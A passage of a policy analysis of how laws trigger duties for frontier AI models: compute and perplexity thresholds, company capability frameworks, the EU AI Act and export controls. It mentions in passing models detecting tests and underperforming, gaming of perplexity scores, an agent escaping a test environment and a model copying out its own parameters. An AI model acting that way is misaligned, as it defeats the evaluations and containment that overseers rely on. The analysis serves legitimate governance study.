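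Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test. It forbids states to develop or keep biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, "whatever their origin or method of production". The convention predates genetic engineering (biologists first cloned recombinant DNA in bacteria in 1973), but it covers engineered viruses as fully as natural ones, as its member states have repeatedly confirmed. It already prohibits a government from making a new toxin for use as a weapon, even if the toxin was designed with a protein-design model.

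The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists of chemicals, called schedules, but its prohibition depends on purpose. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the attack was therefore unlawful even though the schedules did not yet include that family of chemicals. Member states added it the following year.

#### Developers with no harmful purpose

The criterion fits AI developers poorly. A company that sells a chatbot holds software, not a microbe or toxin, and its purpose is to sell a general assistant. The Biological Weapons Convention does cover equipment, but only equipment designed to use microbes or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

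The company's legal position changes if it keeps serving a customer after learning that the customer is making a weapon, because the national criminal laws that implement the treaties can punish people who knowingly help. But this is only a duty to stop helping one known person, which is much narrower than a duty to test a model before release. A purpose test would also miss cases of loss of control in which no one has a harmful purpose.

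A legislator could try a more objective test and forbid any model whose abilities have no peaceful justification. Such a test is workable for chemicals because regulators can judge by quantity, and no hospital needs a tonne of nerve agent. A model's abilities have no comparable quantity, and the skill at growing viruses that would help an attacker would also help a vaccine laboratory. The test might work for a specialised model fine-tuned on methods for making germs deadlier, since the choice of training data would be evidence of purpose. But the developer of a general-purpose model will nearly always have a peaceful justification.

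The Chemical Weapons Convention bases its prohibition on purpose, but it also places routine duties on peaceful companies, triggered by lists of chemicals and production volumes. Governments must declare plants that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. They must also declare most sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors may visit those sites. The 200-tonne threshold has no direct connection with any weapon. Like a compute threshold, it is a proxy that identifies sites with enough equipment to make one.

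### How compute thresholds age

Compute is easy to measure and a company can estimate it before training begins, which no capability test allows. Its weakness as a trigger is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency amount to about sixfold a year. If a capability needs C0 operations today, then after t years it needs

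C(t) = C0 / 6^t

If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6). A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. Biden's executive order set its threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. At the same rate, the requirement would fall about 250-fold by December 2026, so a model could match abilities that took 10^26 operations when the order was issued with about 4 × 10^23.

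These figures are rough because the formula assumes a constant rate and treats all capabilities alike, but the conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate. Even if the fall were only threefold a year, a tenfold reduction would take just over two years, less time than many legislatures need to amend a statute.

A legislature could lower its threshold every year to keep covering the same abilities. If it started at 10^26, the next two thresholds would be about 1.7 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^24. More developers can afford smaller training runs, so each cut would cover more of them and weaken the argument that governments need to supervise only a few companies.

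There is also a case for keeping the compute threshold unchanged, because the aim may be to cover whichever models lead the field, whatever they can do. For years, the leading models needed more compute than their predecessors, but it is no longer safe to assume that they will. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this figure comes from the developer and is more reliable than an outside estimate.

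#### What the laws count

The effect on a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations depends on which operations the law counts. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. *Reinforcement learning* is the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

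Anthropic's figure seems to include that later stage, which could otherwise have pushed the total over the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. So even on California's broad count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models". The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of them, although Kaplan's post adds that many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

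Anthropic probably remains under the California law, which covers a company once it has trained a single model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. But the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold, and a rival whose models all stayed below it would have no duties under the law.

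Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes compute even harder to count because the small model's abilities come partly from the large model's compute. California's definition does not mention distillation.

Nesov also gives a reason to keep compute thresholds for now. They still work if the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that matching it with the methods of late 2026 would still take about 10^26. But if the sixfold rate holds, the requirement will fall below 2 × 10^25 within another year.

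### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies began using capability triggers before governments did. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them signed commitments on frontier safety. Many such promises take an if-then form, in which the company will add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Developers specify these abilities in advance, according to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, which gives the example of being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

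OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets separate thresholds for three areas. Each has a "High" level, which a model reaches in the following ways:

- **Biology and chemistry:** it gives meaningful help to novices who want to make a known biological or chemical threat.
- **Cyber:** it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit serious software flaws.
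- **Self-improvement:** it speeds up OpenAI's research as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This is the area closest to autonomy.

OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" in any area until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A second level, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development. Because the areas are separate, the company can restrict a model's answers about viruses without restricting its help with ordinary programming. OpenAI published a broader governance framework in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes it as covering cyber offence, chemical to nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company also offers up to $50,000 to people who find a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

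Under these frameworks, the company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. California's law gives the frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. This gives companies an incentive to avoid strict, precise thresholds, which make violations easier to catch.

#### What tests can miss

The most realistic tests are expensive. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum describes a trial in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Such a trial measures what legislators care about much more directly than a multiple-choice exam does, but few developers could run one for every release.

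A low score may reflect a poor test. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called *elicitation*, and it takes skill, time and the right tools. If testers cannot switch off a model's refusals, they may learn only that it declined to help, while an attacker who later gets around the refusals can use its full ability. Users may also find better prompts, or connect the model to software that the testers did not have. A model could also detect that it is being tested and underperform.

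The number of test attempts also limits what an evaluation can rule out. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row in about one case in 20. An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts might then expect up to 30 successes. This matters most for cyber, where attempts often take little time or money, and less for biology, where each attempt needs materials and weeks of work.

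Tests also cover only the dangers that someone thought to include, and the leading companies' lists differ. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments address four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research. That list omits harmful manipulation, which is in OpenAI's framework of May 2026, and OpenAI's four headings do not name automated research. A law that copied either list would omit a risk that a major developer considers serious.

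Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, concluded that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expect of them. It worried that an if-then commitment is only as reliable as the test used to decide whether its condition has been met.

Legislators can deal with some of this uncertainty by choosing who bears the burden of proof. A duty that applies only once a test shows the ability rewards a company for testing badly, so legislators could instead apply the duty unless the company shows that the ability is absent, which would reward testing well. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology while saying that it had no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Under this approach, some harmless models will carry unnecessary safeguards that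 can get in the way of legitimate biologists.

### A limit on general capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule that would not depend on choosing between areas of risk. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits to their models' general ability, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, developed the idea by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards.

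Altman and Brockman argue that the limits must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not give the first limit, the body that would check compliance or the penalty for a violation. But Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that in September Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

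#### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p1, p2 and so on up to pN are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its average loss is

L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. Developers measure it on text that they kept out of training, and they do so after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

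Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger. If a better algorithm gives the same predictions for a sixth of the compute, a compute threshold doesn't account for the improvement, but a perplexity limit still applies at the same quality of prediction. Perplexity has also stayed useful for longer than most benchmarks, which models eventually solve. A perplexity limit doesn't require anyone to foresee each danger, because a model past the limit would stay on hold whether the worry was viruses, hacking or loss of control.

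OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156, roughly seven times as fast. Models would therefore reach a limit set on this measure much sooner now than a year earlier. The sample is small, though, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a concern that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, though he doubts that it is.

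#### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he doubts that a limit can be based on loss alone, mainly because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Companies under a limit would put more effort into that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

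OpenAI's models support the main objection. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights that GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differed little in pretraining. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made until late 2025.

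Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the overall open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would move staff and computers to whatever the limit did not cover.

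#### Gaming and stockpiles

A limit on perplexity reverses the usual incentive in testing, because a company would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur.

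A subtler version could be hard to spot. Suppose one token makes up a thousandth of the test text, and a company trains its model to give that token a probability of e^−100. This would add about 0.1 to the average loss. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, the trick would hide nearly eight months of progress at the 2026 rate. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to see whether its score recovers. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice the worst cases but warn that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

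Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, building up a stockpile of unused methods. If somebody stole these methods, or a company broke the agreement, capabilities could jump quickly towards where they would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too. That would be far more intrusive, because officials would have to supervise what researchers work on as well as what they train.

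Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that even a temporary delay is useful, and that developers could improve a flawed standard once they had one. They also think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would address Pachocki's concern that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Their argument is persuasive if the limit is one of several measures. On its own, the limit could give governments false confidence, since Larsen and colleagues themselves think it plausible that today's pretrained models need only more post-training to match the best human AI researchers.

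Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports other figures that could supplement loss, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two are more closely related than perplexity to the danger of losing control of AI. But each requires access to a company's internal records, so a law that used them would need inspectors inside the company.

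Even an accurate measure of general capability would be a poor guide to some specific dangers. If a developer removed most of the virology from a model's training data, the model would become much less useful to someone planning a biological attack, but it would predict computer code almost as well as before. Specialised models are a larger problem. ESM3 predicts proteins, so a limit based on how well a model predicts code or English would not apply to it, however dangerous its designs became.

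## What does the EU AI Act cover and leave out?

The EU AI Act uses several of these triggers because legislators wrote it in two stages. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law about uses of AI. The European Parliament and the member states were still working on the text when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they added a second set of duties for companies that build general-purpose models. The two sets of duties have different triggers and, since an amendment in July 2026, very different timetables.

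### Duties that depend on use

The older rules apply to *AI systems*, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. A company's obligations depend on what the product is for.

Article 5 bans a short list of uses, including social scoring and most systems that infer emotions at work. A longer list of uses counts as "high-risk". It includes AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, and AI in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as education, hiring, policing and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the system, check the quality of its data and make sure people can oversee it. Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. Providers of most other systems have hardly any duties.

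This regime does little about the most severe dangers. Annex III mentions critical infrastructure, so AI that keeps a power grid running safely can be high-risk. But the list does not include programs that help someone attack the grid or programs that design toxins. The Act also places no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so only other laws, mainly criminal law, apply to an attacker working alone.

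### Duties on general-purpose models

The newer regime applies to models regardless of their use. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of Article 3(63). It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many different products. The definition leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release.

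There are two tiers of duty. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

None of these duties requires a provider to check whether the model is dangerous. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two.

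The second tier is for models "with systemic risk". Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models, so a company that releases the weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private.

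#### How a model enters the second tier

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that number if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what officials must consider:

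- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which officials presume to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can challenge the presumption by supplying evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot do so by arguing that its safeguards have made the model safe, because officials would treat those safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

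The guidelines also clarify some of what counts as training compute. If a developer uses another model to generate private training data, it must count the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. If it distills a small model from a larger one, it must count the compute used to produce the larger model's answers, but not the much greater amount used to train the larger model.

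A more basic limitation is that "high-impact capabilities" is a relative term, and the European Commission expects the level it refers to will change as models improve. Suppose that the leading models of 2026 could give a novice real help with a pathogen, and that by 2029 a small company could train an equally helpful model with 10^24 operations. The danger would be the same, but the model would be far behind the leaders, and the Commission would have difficulty calling its capabilities equivalent to theirs. The second tier is designed for the most advanced models, and a dangerous model is not always one of them. Compute thresholds also become outdated, as the previous section explained, although the Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new statute.

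### Protein and genome models

The definition in Article 3(63) sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's indicative test sets one at 10^23 training operations and also requires that a model can generate language, or images or video from text. Officials chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they believe no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

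Large biological models easily pass the first half of the test. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 operations. Evo 2, a genome model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The rule of thumb used earlier for ESM3 gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24

which is 22 times the Commission's threshold.

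They almost certainly fail the second half, because ESM3 produces proteins and Evo 2 produces DNA sequences. Nobody uses DNA sequences to hold a conversation or explain a proof, so they lack the property that made officials choose language, though someone could argue that a string of the letters A, C, G and T is text, especially as the Commission counts computer code as text. The guidelines have no biological example. The closest is a model of weather patterns or physical systems trained with 10^24 operations, which the Commission puts out of scope if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

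A model that fails the test can still count as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general. There is an argument for including Evo 2 on this basis, because it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences for many kinds of organism, and Article 3(63) does not require the "distinct tasks" to come from different fields. But the Commission's examples exclude even a speech-transcription model that passes both halves of the test, because transcription is a single narrow skill. Under the Commission's current reading, neither ESM3 nor Evo 2 is likely to qualify. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could change its reading without an amendment to the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject that reading.

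Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but Article 51 allows the Commission to designate only *general-purpose* models, so the annex does not apply to specialised ones. The mention is more useful for covering a chatbot that can also read and write DNA.

Even if the Commission did accept Evo 2 as general-purpose, its developers would have few duties at first. At about a fifth of 10^25 operations, the model would be in the first tier, and its open release would probably exempt them from half of that tier's duties, leaving a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. They would have to assess biological misuse only after a second decision, to designate the model, and the annex gives mixed support for that. Its reference to the state of the art "for each modality" favours designating a leading genome model, but it also counts users, and genome models have few compared with a chatbot.

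### Four named dangers

Article 55 refers only to "systemic risks", and the Act's definition of that term mentions public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from nearly 1,000 interested parties and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a second-tier model must assess:

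- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

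So the law has a purely AI-specific trigger but covers risks across domains. One set of duties and one supervisor cover biology, cyber and loss of control. Signatories must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list, which matters because a fixed list would soon be incomplete.

The duty to report incidents is similarly broad. The European Commission interprets it to include serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company. A traditional cybersecurity law would treat such a case as theft, but under the AI Act it is also evidence about loss of control. The same officials receive reports about cybersecurity and about loss of control.

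Companies can choose whether to sign the code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the AI Office how it does so, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The code is therefore less voluntary than the US executive order of June 2026, which places no duties on developers that decline to take part.

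### The exclusions

Article 2 takes several activities out of the Act. Three of them matter for severe risks.

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. A surveillance system sold to both an army and a police force is therefore still covered. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not models, so a company that sells a general-purpose model to both the public and a defence ministry keeps its duties for the model, even though the ministry's weapon or intelligence system is exempt. The text does not clearly exempt a model built only for the ministry, but the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and a government would probably rely on that.

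**Scientific research.** The Act excludes AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research and development, such as a university's model for its own experiments. If a company sells the same model for other work, research is no longer its sole purpose. Drug discovery is less clear, because pharmaceutical companies do research for profit and the article does not mention profit. The developer of a protein-design model may therefore have a second argument for exemption, even if it loses the first one about generality. The exclusion depends on the developer's purpose, regardless of what harm the model could do if misused.

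**Development before release.** The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The exemption is meant to let companies experiment without paperwork, but some dangers arise during experiments, such as theft of a model's parameters or a model escaping from its test environment.

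The Commission narrows this last exclusion considerably for the largest models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model *will* pass 10^25 operations. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate passes that threshold. It also considers that, for assessing risks, a model's life begins with that run. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of development activity, and a court may one day have to resolve the conflict.

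### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies can use a powerful model internally long before they sell it, or without ever selling it. Whether the Act applies to such use depends mainly on the phrase "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. On an ordinary reading, a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to anyone.

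The Act's preamble takes a broader view. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes, only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On that basis, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as on the market when the company's internal use of it is essential to something the company provides to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the point.

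Under this rule, whether the duties apply to an unreleased model depends on how the company uses it. If the model checks every request to a chatbot sold in France, it is essential to that service, so the duties apply. They also apply if the company uses the model to choose among job applicants in Dublin. If the model writes code for the company's next model, it is unclear whether they apply, because the company can say that research for a future product is not essential to anything it sells today. If engineers are only testing the model, they can rely on the exclusion for development.

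Another part of the guidelines may cover more internal models than this rule does. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a company sells one version in the EU and keeps a more capable version from the same run for its own staff, the internal version counts as part of a model already on the market, and the company must continue to assess risks and report incidents for both. This part of the guidelines does not cover a model from a new run that the company never intends to sell.

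The difference would matter for an incident like the agent's escape at OpenAI in September 2026. If the agent's model came from the same training run as a product on sale in Europe, the provider could have to investigate the incident and perhaps report it. The Act would probably not apply to the same incident if the model was entirely new and only being tested. Leicht's complaint that product rules miss models inside companies is therefore partly right about the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines interpret "market" broadly enough to cover some of these models, but the guidelines are not binding and do not cover the use of AI to build better AI.

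The duties also apply only to models that have some connection with the EU. A later section covers companies that use this limit to avoid the Act.

### Arguments about neutrality

The Commission presented its 2021 proposal for the Act as technology-neutral and "future-proof". In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected that two tiers of obligations for general-purpose models would break with that approach. They argued that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. DOT Europe, a trade association for technology companies, made much the same objection.

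An academic study of the definition of AI, the approach to risk, and enforcement in nine policy documents on the Act, including the Commission's proposal and the final text, concluded that this break with neutrality had helped to future-proof the law. The broad, neutral definition of an AI system was useful because it can include new techniques. But a law that only listed uses would have been badly out of date when chatbots spread, since nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance. The specific rules for these models widened the Act's reach. The study also found drawbacks to neutrality. High-risk duties written in general language leave the details to private standards bodies, where industry has strong influence, and companies may play down risks when they assess themselves.

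Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) are less favourable in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, though the paper presents the authors' personal views. They argue that training compute may be neither sufficient nor necessary for judging a model's risk, and that distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models could soon make it a poor proxy. They also think the Act assumes too simple a chain, in which one company builds a model, another turns it into a product and a third uses it. In practice, developers combine several models, and the Act barely covers platforms that host thousands of models.

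Two of their examples are especially relevant to severe risks. AI agents fit neither part of the Act well, because much of the danger depends on which tools and permissions a customer gives the agent. Providers of first-tier models also have no duty to monitor incidents after release or to inform the companies that use the model about them. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations turned out to be good at hacking, its provider might learn this only from news reports.

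The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because the study defends placing duties on general-purpose models at all, while Meyers and colleagues mostly criticise the compute threshold that decides which models get the heavier duties. Legislators could keep the duties and change the trigger, and Article 51 already lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. The study argues persuasively that a purely use-based Act would have missed general-purpose models. But because it analyses legal and political texts, it can show that the law's scope grew but not that the law made anyone safer. Meyers and colleagues are right that compute is a weak sign of danger, and biological models illustrate this better than chatbots do. Evo 2 falls below the 10^25 threshold, and lowering the threshold would not bring it in, because a model must first count as general-purpose.

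The rules on fine-tuning support their criticism too. In the European Commission's view, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, or 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of this, so a person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and republishes it would usually have no duties under this part of the Act. The original provider must account for such changes when it assesses risks before release, since it cannot do much about them later.

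### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, changed the AI Act's timetable. It took effect on 27 July, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dates below come from Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
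| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to investigate and fine those providers; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for sexual images of real people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
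| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The amendment delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products. It did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added late and which are now enforceable. The developer of a leading chatbot must already assess whether it could help someone build a weapon. Most of the law as originally planned is not yet enforceable, so an employer in the EU can still use a hiring program that meets none of the high-risk requirements.

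No developer needs the Commission's permission to release a model. Commission officials can demand documents, test a model themselves or through independent experts, and ask for access to its source code. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, they can request that the provider reduce it. They can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though withdrawal is much less useful for an open-weight model. A provider that ignores one of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

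The maximum fine for a banned use is 7% of turnover or €35 million, so a large company could be fined more than twice as much for using AI to read its employees' emotions as for failing to assess whether its model could help cause an epidemic. That is an odd ranking of the two harms, though the amounts may matter less than the power to take a model off the European market.

The amendment also strengthened the AI Office's powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. Officials can inspect premises, order a company to keep data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies.

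General-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything from one pre-training run as a single model, so the 2027 deadline seems to cover later versions of these models too, and a company could release a much-improved version in late 2026 and still have months before the duties apply to it.

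## How far do export controls reach AI models?

The EU AI Act applies mainly to models that enter the European market, while export controls let governments decide which goods, software and technical information may leave the country, and who may receive them. The same officials may have to rule on fermenters that could grow anthrax, software that breaks into phones, and chips that train AI models. Export law is the oldest working cross-domain regime, but it is meant mainly to keep technology away from hostile governments and weapons makers, rather than to make the technology safe.

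In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations.

### Lists and catch-all controls

Governments agree on most of their control lists in four international groups. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, two others cover nuclear technology and missiles, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and most other dual-use technology, including computers. These agreements are not legally binding, so each member has to write the entries into its own law. The US Commerce Control List and the annex to the EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) use the same ten categories. An exporter looks for an entry that matches the product, then checks whether that entry requires a licence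 for the destination.

One office issues export licences across domains, while specialists in fields such as pathogens or electronics define the technical entries. This suggests that a single framework for AI could keep such specialists involved, though Wang and colleagues fear it would push them aside.

A *catch-all control* applies to unlisted items because of their end use or end user. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if officials say it may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that could carry them. The article also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods already exported without permission. An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it, and officials then decide whether to require a licence. Part 744 of the American regulations contains similar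 controls and adds restrictions on named organisations and on particular uses, such as work for certain foreign military intelligence services.

Catch-all controls can cover an AI model that is not on any control list. If a European company knew that a foreign customer wanted the parameters of its protein-design model for a biological weapon, Article 4 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation would apply, even though the AI Act probably would not. But these controls apply only if somebody knows about the weapon.

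BIS can supply that knowledge itself. In an "is informed" letter, it tells a company privately that a certain export now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China. They normally concern particular customers, and a public rule often follows.

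### What counts as an export

Sending a file abroad is an export, just as shipping goods is. Under the *deemed export* rule in American law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can open its design files. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

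Section 734.7 of the American regulations exempts most published software and technology, meaning material that the public can obtain and pass on freely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exemption with the free-speech values of the First Amendment. It lets scientists publish papers and programmers share open-source code without a licence. It also exempts open-weight models from both the list and the catch-all controls. A developer can therefore publish a model's parameters without a licence, even if it might need one to send them privately to a single foreign company.

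### Intrusion software and laboratory instruments

Two earlier controls show how hard it can be to write entries for dual-use technology. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members agreed to control products connected with *intrusion software*, meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or run someone else's instructions. They were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

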